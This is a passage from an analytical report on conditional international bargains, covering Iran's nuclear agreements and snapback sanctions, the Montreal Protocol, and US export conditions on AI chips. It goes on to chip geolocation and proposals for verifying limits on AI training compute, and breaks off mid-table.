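They also distrusted Iran's account of its past. In January 2018 Israeli agents took an archive from Tehran documenting nuclear weapons work before 2004, and the IAEA later found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. In June 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had still not given technically credible explanations (UN News, 2025). The traces seem to come mainly from old activities. They are good evidence that Iran had hidden things from inspectors, but they do not show that it exceeded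 the 2015 limits while the United States was observing the agreement.

### The American exit and Iran's response

The 2015 agreement was a political commitment, not a treaty ratified by the US Senate. Four months before it was concluded, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump left it in May 2018 and restored all the American sanctions by November. He objected to the terms and was not responding to an IAEA finding that Iran had exceeded the limits. European governments stayed in the agreement and tried to protect trade with Iran, but most large companies valued the American market more. By most estimates, Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to below half a million.

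Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. From May 2019 it abandoned them in announced steps, usually 60 days apart, and offered to return to them if Europe made up for the lost oil sales. In July it exceeded the 300 kg limit on low-enriched uranium and then the 3.67 percent limit on enrichment. By January 2020 it recognised no limit on centrifuges. It argued that the agreement allowed it to stop meeting its commitments if the United States reimposed sanctions.

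Iran's first breaches were open, limited and easy to reverse, like the countermeasures Washington later used over New START. Its later steps were much more dangerous. Iran enriched uranium to 20 percent in January 2021, cut back inspections in February and reached 60 percent in April, after sabotage at its main enrichment plant. It could dilute the uranium, but its engineers would keep what they had learned about better centrifuges, and the IAEA could not fully reconstruct what its cameras had not recorded.

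President Biden tried to revive the agreement in 2021 and 2022. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and Biden's negotiators replied that he had no power to give one. Iran also wanted the IAEA to close its investigation of the undeclared sites, and the talks failed.

### How snapback works

Snapback is a rule that restores suspended penalties unless there is a decision to keep them suspended. A new UN sanctions resolution needs nine of the 15 votes on the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member. In 2015 the negotiators had to address Western governments' fear that Russia or China would protect Iran by vetoing new sanctions after the Council lifted the existing ones.

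Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, therefore reversed what the Council had to vote on. The procedure had four steps.

1. A party to the agreement notified the Council that another party was failing to perform its commitments to a significant extent.
2. This started a 30-day clock, during which the Council had to vote on a resolution to continue the relief.
3. If the Council adopted the resolution, the sanctions stayed suspended.
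4. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically at the end of the 30 days.

A veto could only block the resolution to continue sanctions relief, so Russia and China could not use one to stop sanctions from returning. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could ensure their return by vetoing that resolution. The right to start the process would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement took effect.

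The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. It had left the agreement but claimed it was still entitled to do so because the resolution listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 members of the Council objected, and the Council's presidents refused to proceed. Although the procedure was protected from a veto, members could still dispute who was entitled to start it.

By 2025 the American benefits had been gone for seven years, and monitoring was failing too. On 12 June the IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began (IAEA, 2025). Rasanah's *Iran at a Nuclear Crossroads* reports that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contained more than ten significant quantities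 of uranium-235.

Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day clock on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran met three conditions. PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* lists these as direct talks with the United States, full cooperation with the IAEA and an account of the uranium enriched to 60 percent. On 9 September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but the Europeans did not think this was enough.

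On 19 September the Council voted on continuing the relief. The measure failed without a veto, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed a week later by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Russia and China rejected their return as unlawful.

The snapback procedure worked as intended, but the inspectors did not return. Iran halted the Cairo agreement and formally cancelled it in November after the IAEA's board demanded information on the stockpile (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Snapback is most useful as a threat against a government that still has sanctions relief to lose. Iran had already lost most of its relief to American sanctions, and the Europeans had a reason to act on their threat before it expired.

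The restored UN sanctions are now harder to lift than to keep, because lifting them requires a new resolution that Britain, France or the United States can veto. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) notes that economic relief for Iran therefore depends partly on a divided Security Council. The rule that restored the sanctions was meant to make relief reversible, but it has also made any future offer of UN relief less believable.

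### The June 2026 memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, less than 48 hours after American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva, according to *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026). Iran blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States later blockaded Iran. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April and then a memorandum of understanding to end the war.

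*Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the presidents signed the memorandum on 17 June, Trump at Versailles and Masoud Pezeshkian in Tehran. Arab News gives the date as 14 June, the day Pakistan announced the deal. The Washington Examiner's *READ IN FULL* (2026) reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had apparently signed electronically that day, which may explain the earlier date. Other reports mention 19 June because officials had planned a ceremony in Switzerland that day.

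NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) and Axios' *READ* (2026), which transcribed an American official reading the text aloud, give almost identical terms. Iran repeated its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed to settle the future of its enriched uranium by a method still to be negotiated, which would at least include diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Until a final deal, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region.

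Most of the early benefits went to Iran. The United States was to allow Iranian oil exports immediately, make frozen Iranian funds available and end its blockade within 30 days. Lincy and Caves (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MoU*, call this an economic windfall that required little of Iran. Iran did have to let commercial ships through the strait, which was worth a great deal to the rest of the world. A senior American official, quoted by KQ2, described the relief as a "dial" that Washington would turn up as Iran's behaviour improved.

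The text supports that description for shipping. The blockade was to ease in proportion to the traffic that Iran restored, which anyone could verify by counting ships. The oil waivers had no such link to Iran's conduct. They were due on signature and were to last until sanctions ended. In practice, the Treasury issued a licence that ran only to 21 August, so Washington could withdraw the benefit by not renewing the licence.

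The nuclear terms were much vaguer. Iran's promise to keep its programme unchanged had no baseline, since the IAEA could not see the stockpile. The memorandum also did not specify how far Iran would dilute its uranium. Diluting 440.9 kg from 60 percent to the old limit of 3.67 percent with natural uranium would produce about 8.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, more than 40 times what the 2015 agreement allowed. Iran would need working centrifuges and more time to turn this into bomb material, but where it was kept would still matter. Davenport reports that Trump apparently wanted it shipped abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* suggests sending it to a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, selling it or storing it above ground under IAEA supervision.

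The two governments disagreed about inspections within a week. On 22 June Vance said that Iran had agreed to invite IAEA inspectors back, according to The Korea Times' *Iran agreed to invite IAEA inspectors back into country* (2026). The next day Iran's foreign ministry said inspectors would not visit the bombed sites. Grossi pointed out that the IAEA could not supervise dilution without inspecting. "This is going to happen," he said, in ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). An Iranian deputy foreign minister replied that the final agreement would settle the matter. Grossi was right that the memorandum required inspectors eventually, but it gave no date for their return, so Iran could refuse them in June without clearly breaking it.

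The order of the steps was also unclear. Paragraph 13 made negotiations on a final deal depend on both sides starting and continuing to carry out the ceasefire, the reopening of the strait, the end of the blockade, the oil waivers and the release of funds. Iran called this "commitment for commitment", according to *Iran delegation leaves Zurich* (2026), a report by its state broadcaster, Press TV. By 29 June, Iran was insisting that talks would begin only after the terms had taken effect. Yet paragraph 11 left the procedure for releasing the frozen funds to be agreed "during the negotiations", so on a strict reading neither the talks nor the release of funds could begin before the other.

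Negotiators could have worked around this if the ceasefire had held. They met in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June and agreed to set up working groups on nuclear issues, sanctions, monitoring and disputes. Later that month the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated. The two sides met once more in Doha, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after further attacks. Five days later, Sputnik's *Iranian Foreign Ministry Reports Crisis in Implementation of Memorandum With United States* (2026) reported Iran's statement that implementation was in crisis.

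The 60 days for reaching a final deal ran out on 16 August. That month Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that the memorandum imposed no 60-day deadline on Iran and that talks had not begun because the United States had violated the memorandum, according to TRT Haber's *İran*. The memorandum did set a maximum of 60 days, though it attached no penalty to missing it. Baghaei's claim that talks had not begun depended on treating the June meetings as talks about implementation only. Vance had spoken of progress on nuclear questions, while Baghaei said the two sides had discussed no details. Each government also blamed the other for the fighting, and the memorandum gave nobody the authority to judge who had broken it first. It only committed the parties to setting up a mechanism to monitor implementation.

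By September the IAEA had been unable to enter any declared nuclear facility in Iran since June and could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, according to a joint statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States, published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Iran had also not told the agency the exact location of a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that the supreme leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). He also expected Iran to rebuild its damaged plants.

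### Cheating and broken promises

Critics of these agreements usually argue that North Korea and Iran never meant to keep them. Defenders reply that the United States could not guarantee benefits after the president who signed them left office. The timing of each breach helps distinguish between these explanations.

North Korea probably began acquiring centrifuges in the late 1990s, while it was receiving fuel oil under the agreement and Clinton, whose government had negotiated it, was still president. The later change of president therefore can't explain why the programme began. North Korea may have wanted insurance because the reactors and the easing of sanctions were late, but it would have bought the same equipment just as secretly if it had been planning to cheat. The change of president mattered more to how the agreement ended, because Bush's advisers distrusted it from the start and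 gave up the plutonium freeze more readily than Clinton's probably would have.

With Iran the order was reversed. The IAEA found that Iran kept the 2015 limits while it was receiving sanctions relief, and Iran exceeded them a year after the United States withdrew. This is strong evidence that the American withdrawal caused the agreement to break down, though it does not prove that Iran would have stayed within the limits indefinitely. Iran might have waited for them to expire and then built a larger programme. Even in that case, other states would have had years of warning and inspection that they no longer had by 2021.

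Broken promises also change who wins arguments inside the other government. The Yale Review of International Studies' *The Ghost in the Machine* argues that Iranian hardliners used the American withdrawal to discredit the moderates who had supported the deal. That seems plausible, and the attack in February 2026, two days after a round of talks, must have strengthened the hardliners' case. Opponents of inspections could now say that negotiating had not protected Iran from sanctions or bombs.

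Ratification by the Senate would help only a little. The ABM and INF treaties were both ratified, and American presidents withdrew from both on six months' notice. Giving benefits that a later president cannot take back, such as cash or a finished power station, would help more. But the other country could then keep those benefits even if it cheated.

Negotiators can reduce this difficulty by exchanging steps that are about equally hard to reverse. A temporary oil licence is a reasonable exchange for a pause in enrichment because either side can end its part quickly. Permanent access to frozen money is better matched with something Iran cannot easily undo, such as shipping uranium out of the country. The 2013 interim deal came close to this by tying two cash payments to the dilution of measured amounts of uranium. The 2026 memorandum promised Iran its frozen funds without specifying how much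 uranium it had to dilute in return.

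## Access to technology tied to conduct: ozone chemicals and AI chips

Governments offered North Korea and Iran money, fuel and relief from sanctions. They can also offer access to a technology or a market, and withhold it from states that don't meet the terms. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did this with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States is trying something similar with AI chips, but it writes most of the conditions itself.

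### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and later amendments required them to stop by 1996. Developing countries that used only small amounts had until 2010 to stop.

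The indicator is a set of figures that each government reports every year. A country's consumption is what it produces plus what it imports, minus what it exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. If Brenn makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50, it has consumed 70 tonnes. Calculating this is much easier than counting leaking refrigerators, and one country's exports should roughly match what others report as imports. But a government that wants to hide production can leave it out of its report.

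Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They later extended the import ban to products such as refrigerators. A non-member that met the limits and supplied its data could trade as if it had joined, so access depended on conduct, not only membership. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances, joined in 1992.

Developing countries also received money from a fund created in 1990, which has paid more than $4 billion towards the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its larger grants came in instalments that depended on verified cuts. In 1999, for example, it agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to close its CFC production.

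A ten-member committee examines suspected breaches. Another state in the treaty, the secretariat or the state concerned can raise a case. The treaty's full membership then decides whether to offer help, issue a caution or suspend privileges such as trade and funding.

In May 1995, Russia itself told the other members that it would miss the 1996 deadline because its economy had collapsed and its factories could not afford to convert. That December, the members supported international aid for Russia but made it conditional on progress and better data. Over Russia's objections, they also restricted its CFC exports, mostly to other former Soviet states.

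The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, provided about $60 million to help Russian companies stop using the chemicals. In October 1998 ten governments promised another $19 million to close the factories that made them. Russia ended production in December 2000, five years late.

Russia admitted the problem in advance and complied once others paid. This fits Chayes and Chayes's view that states often breach treaties because they lack the means to comply. The export limits may also have helped. Smugglers were selling Russian CFCs in the West, where the phase-out had raised prices, and a government that could profit from those sales would have had less reason to close its plants.

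### The missing CFC-11

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam, was disappearing from the atmosphere only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Leaks from old foam, which continue for decades, could not easily explain a sudden rise.

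The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam producers, and 18 companies admitted using the banned gas, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China. They could not locate the rest because few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

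China inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal producers and promised better monitoring. The other members pressed it for explanations but did not formally find it in breach. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase. The air samples had revealed a violation that did not appear in the reported figures, but only about five years after it began.

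Tying access to conduct worked unusually well for CFCs. Chemical companies soon had substitutes, so states gave up little by complying. Most states depended on trade with members, so staying outside was expensive. Other governments could measure traces of a violator's emissions in the air without its permission. It also helped that the United States expected to benefit from cutting its own CFCs even if no other country did the same. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow bargain, which is a reason not to expect the same success where states must give up more to comply.

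### Conditions on an export licence

A smuggled AI chip emits nothing that a foreign monitoring station could detect, so governments concentrate on checks before the seller ships any chips. They care where chips go partly because a developer's supply of chips limits how much computing power it can use to train models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export licence. It can specify in the licence who receives the chips, what the recipient may use them for, where they must stay and how the recipient must guard them.

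The bureau's validated end-user programme approves customers instead of individual deliveries. When the bureau opened it to data centres in 2024, applicants had to describe their security and customers, report regularly and accept visits. Burga notes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that a 2025 version also required applicants to be able to verify that chips had stayed in the approved country.

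The bureau can also withdraw this status, as it announced in August 2025 that it would for Samsung and SK Hynix factories in China. It did so because American policy had changed, and it had not accused either company of a breach. Customers have less reason to accept burdensome conditions if they may lose access even when they comply.

American officials sometimes visit a buyer to check that exported goods are where they should be, though a visit shows only where the goods are that day. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave foreign governments 60 days to allow a requested check. If they didn't, it would put the buyer on a list that restricts shipments, and after another 60 days it could impose much stricter controls. China's commerce ministry then allowed more visits, and by August 2023 the bureau had taken dozens of Chinese companies off the first list. Chinese officials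 had an incentive to cooperate because they knew exactly what would restore access.

### The H200 terms

The H200 is an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell the H200 to China and began judging applications case by case. The table summarises the main conditions in the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

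| Condition | Evidence required before export | Ease of checking after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| China receives no more than half the computing power that US customers received from the same chip | Sales figures | Easy, from company records |
| The chip stays below set performance limits | Tests on a sample by an independent US laboratory | Unnecessary if the tests were sound |
| No military or weapons use | Exporter's confirmation | Hard inside China |
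| No remote access for banned users | Buyer's screening procedures and a list of intended foreign users | Possible with access to data-centre records |
| Cloud customers do not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users | Exporter's verification, through the buyer if necessary | Very hard, because a model is a file that anyone can copy |
| The site is secure | Description of the site | Fairly easy with a visit |

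The bureau reserved the right to confirm these claims by any method it thought appropriate, but the rule does not specify any inspection or location check after delivery. The terms restrict American sellers and Chinese companies but impose no obligations on the Chinese government, which does not have to limit any of its own programmes in return for the chips.

The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. If so, Nvidia's applications may have received less scrutiny than the written conditions suggest.

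Approvals did not quickly lead to deliveries. An official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that by May the bureau had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, which its records marked as not yet shipped.

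Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, before stopping shipments without explanation. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

### Evidence of smuggling

Chips also reach China without a licence. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro Computer, a server maker and Nvidia customer, with smuggling, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). One co-founded the company. Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* puts the hardware's value at $2.5 billion.

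Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had previously played down such diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that the chips were diverted after several resales.

Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips. The chips often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and Nvidia had tried to inspect the shipments. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes Huang as saying, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed.

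Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. But Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives, so the Justice Department's investigation should provide better evidence. Nvidia did not need proof to cut off supplies. A seller can make future deliveries depend on access, which is much simpler than recovering delivered chips.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024. In June 2026, servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips sold on China's grey market for about $1 million, nearly double the American list price, according to The Next Web (2026). The high price suggests that the controls made the chips scarce in China, but it also shows how much smugglers could earn.

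### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help reveal roughly where it is. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures the time, t, that the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance between them, d, must satisfy

d ≤ ct/2,

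where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Malaysia. The chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. It therefore can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometres, but the 600-kilometre limit is safer if a smuggler might use a faster link.

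A slow reply is much less informative. A reply after 20 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres. That range includes parts of China, but the chip might still be in Malaysia on a busy network. Smugglers can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but to make it seem closer they would need a device near the landmark that could sign with the chip's key. Burga thinks that extracting thousands of keys would be very difficult, although a hostile state that had the chips might manage it.

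Disconnecting the chip is easier. The landmark then gets no reply, which is suspicious but could also mean that the chip has broken or is still in a box. If 1 percent of 100,000 honestly used chips stopped replying each month, the bureau would have 1,000 false alarms a month to investigate. It could reasonably start with customers whose chips all stopped replying in the same week.

The method also works poorly near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so even a very fast reply might not show which country a chip is in. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that early demonstrations could locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles. It also reports that Nvidia's location software seemed to work only on Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200. Even if the software did work on H200s sold legally to China, the bureau would already know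 the country and would want to know which Chinese organisation was using them.

### Checks that could start within a year

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has compared several checks that it thinks the United States could introduce in about a year. The table is based on *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026).

| Check | Cost and best use | Main weakness |
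|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High; suited to risky exports | Needs many staff |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Lower than a visit | The host can stage it or use AI to fake the video |
| Signal delay | Relatively low; gives frequent updates | Sees little while chips are in transit or storage |
| Search for hidden owners and links to banned companies | Uses existing commercial software; suited to screening before a sale | Does not monitor the buyer afterwards |
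| Comparison of the declared use with the buyer's known business | Uses public records | A plausible business may still misuse the chips |

Avellar suggests combining methods, for example using signal delay to find suspicious cases and then ordering a video tour or a visit. The bureau has a small budget and outdated technology, so exporters or accredited private auditors might do much of the checking. Exporters know their customers but also profit from selling to them, which is a good reason to prefer independent auditors for riskier sales.

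### Burga's proposal

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, proposes making access to chips depend on their built-in safeguards. An American rule had let companies in many countries receive up to 1,700 chips a year, each equivalent to Nvidia's H100, without a licence. Burga would lower this cap to 200 for buyers in less trusted countries, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features.

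The first such feature could be a location check, which many advanced chips can already support. Later ones might slow a chip down in a forbidden place or require a renewable licence to run at full speed. Chip companies would have to show that these features were hard to defeat, and the bureau could revoke certification if someone found a way around them.

The plan would set a higher import limit for secure chips than for less secure ones, but neither limit would exceed the old one. This would reduce the harm if every safeguard proved useless, because buyers still couldn't import more than before. Chip companies would have a commercial reason to improve security, although the expense might not be justified if few customers reach the cap. Burga would not offer the higher limit to China or Russia, because their governments might be able to defeat the safeguards.

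The licence exception was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration soon said it would not enforce. The bureau formally rescinded most of the scheme in November 2026, so Burga's idea would probably have to be part of a new rule.

### The rules in late 2026

A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad without importing a chip. The bureau began to restrict this on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

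The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, counted across data centres that share work as a single system. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American companies there.

Customers can try to stay below such a threshold by splitting work among several providers. Tang and Tran report that if a user could split a job among ten clusters, regulators might need a threshold ten times lower to catch it. The lower threshold would require providers to collect more information about ordinary customers, including universities and small companies. Counting linked data centres together helps, but a customer could still rent from several that were not linked.

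Congress is considering stricter laws. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power to block sales to China. Both have bipartisan support. The administration is less enthusiastic about new limits on older chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they were unnecessary, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

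### Auditing chips inside China

Critics of the H200 terms argue that the United States can't enforce them once the chips arrive. A buyer could pass chips to another company or hide a military customer behind a shell company. Tang and Tran add that China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces makes it hard to say what counts as military use.

Avellar replies that a check can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion harder. The inspection visits in China after October 2022 also suggest that Beijing will sometimes admit inspectors to keep its access to technology. The United States could release chips in batches, with each batch depending on an audit of the last, like the instalments paid to Iran under the 2013 interim deal. The January rule does not require such a schedule.

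Delivering the chips in batches would not help after the final delivery, since a chip can run for years. A renewable licence built into the chip would let the seller withdraw the benefit later, but Chinese officials would probably see it as a weapon in their own data centres. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in another chip, the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any. Stronger enforcement may therefore make the chips less attractive to the buyers whose conduct it is meant to influence.

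### Chinese chips as a substitute

Export conditions stop working if buyers can go elsewhere. Beijing has reportedly approved some imports only if companies also buy Chinese chips, and Tang and Tran see no sign that H200 sales have weakened its drive for self-sufficiency. In a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues describe how Huawei has helped build a chip supply chain that can withstand sanctions. American controls may have helped create this competitor, though they were meant to hold it back.

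Replacements for CFCs made it cheaper for countries to comply with the Montreal Protocol, whereas a replacement for the H200 AI chip makes it easier for a country to refuse American terms.

China's own chips do not yet meet its companies' demand. Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimated that the January rule could let Chinese buyers purchase almost a million H200s, more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories would make in 2026. The high grey-market prices also show that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's best products. But the chips waiting in Hong Kong are strong evidence that Beijing may decline a benefit its companies want, and conditions can influence those companies only if Beijing lets them buy.

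### China's rare-earth controls

China also restricts goods that the United States needs. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. In October it added five more and extended its controls to some products made abroad with Chinese materials.

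After a summit between Trump and Xi, China suspended the October controls for a year from November 2025. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the licences introduced in April 2025 are still required.

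China also sets conditions on end users. It has suspended a general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, but still forbids exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Qiao-Franco and colleagues conclude that China designed its export-control system mainly for deterrence and coercion.

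Mutual dependence could support a conditional bargain, since each government has something the other wants and can quickly withhold it. The suspensions of November 2025 were a bargain of this kind. But in its short announcement of the latest extension, the Chinese commerce ministry did not say what the United States must do to obtain another. American companies therefore can't tell which decision in Washington would bring the controls back, and American officials can't easily plan to avoid making that decision.

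China's leverage also makes it riskier for the United States to enforce its own terms. If the bureau discovered that a Chinese company had given the army access to H200s, it could stop further sales, but China might respond by cutting off materials that American factories need. Because the suspension comes up for renewal every two months, officials would often have a reason to postpone a penalty.

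## Limits on AI development and how they would be checked

The United States can attach conditions to the AI chips it sells. A limit on AI development would also have to cover chips that a state already owns or makes itself, and rival governments would each have to accept it. Researchers who design such agreements most often propose limiting training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

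During training, a developer feeds a model data and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Models trained with more calculations have generally been more capable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They propose limiting the number of calculations used in training instead, because it is easier to define and a developer can estimate it in advance. A large training run also needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few manufacturers, and these chips are much easier to trace than data or ideas.

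### Counting the calculations

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip actually achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose Brenn has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. It runs them at 40 percent utilisation for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds. The total is

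10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

If Arden knows only the number of chips and the dates, it has to guess the utilisation. Brenn's total would be half as large at 20 percent utilisation and one and a half times as large at 60 percent. Chips also work faster with less precise numbers, so an agreement must specify which operations count. Scher and colleagues would count the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

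*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an agreement can also limit processing speed. Inspectors can work out the top speed of a group of chips from an inventory, without knowing what the chips did. But a slow group can complete a large training run if it has enough time.

### What states would declare

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. They have therefore drafted a strict agreement that the United States and China would lead.

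| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, with code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing; only listed methods allowed |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under the ban, states could keep using these models but could not train them much further.

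Within 120 days, each state would have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or two ordinary eight-chip servers, into declared sites. The state would register the location, type, number and network connections of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and broken chips would still count until inspectors had overseen their destruction. New START used a similar database and notices, but for several hundred missiles and bombers on each side.

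*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI survey, covers ways to check a state's claims about where its chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether a tested model is the one the state uses. A state would declare its chips and keep a record of what they did.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, considers rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. States would declare the models, data and code involved, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential.

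### What inspectors would check

The simplest check is to visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stay there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, although it takes a lot of work and can't monitor continuously. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips and a state could spread a training run over several buildings.

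Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that a violator who evades one might still be caught by another.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; states may not trust the supplier |
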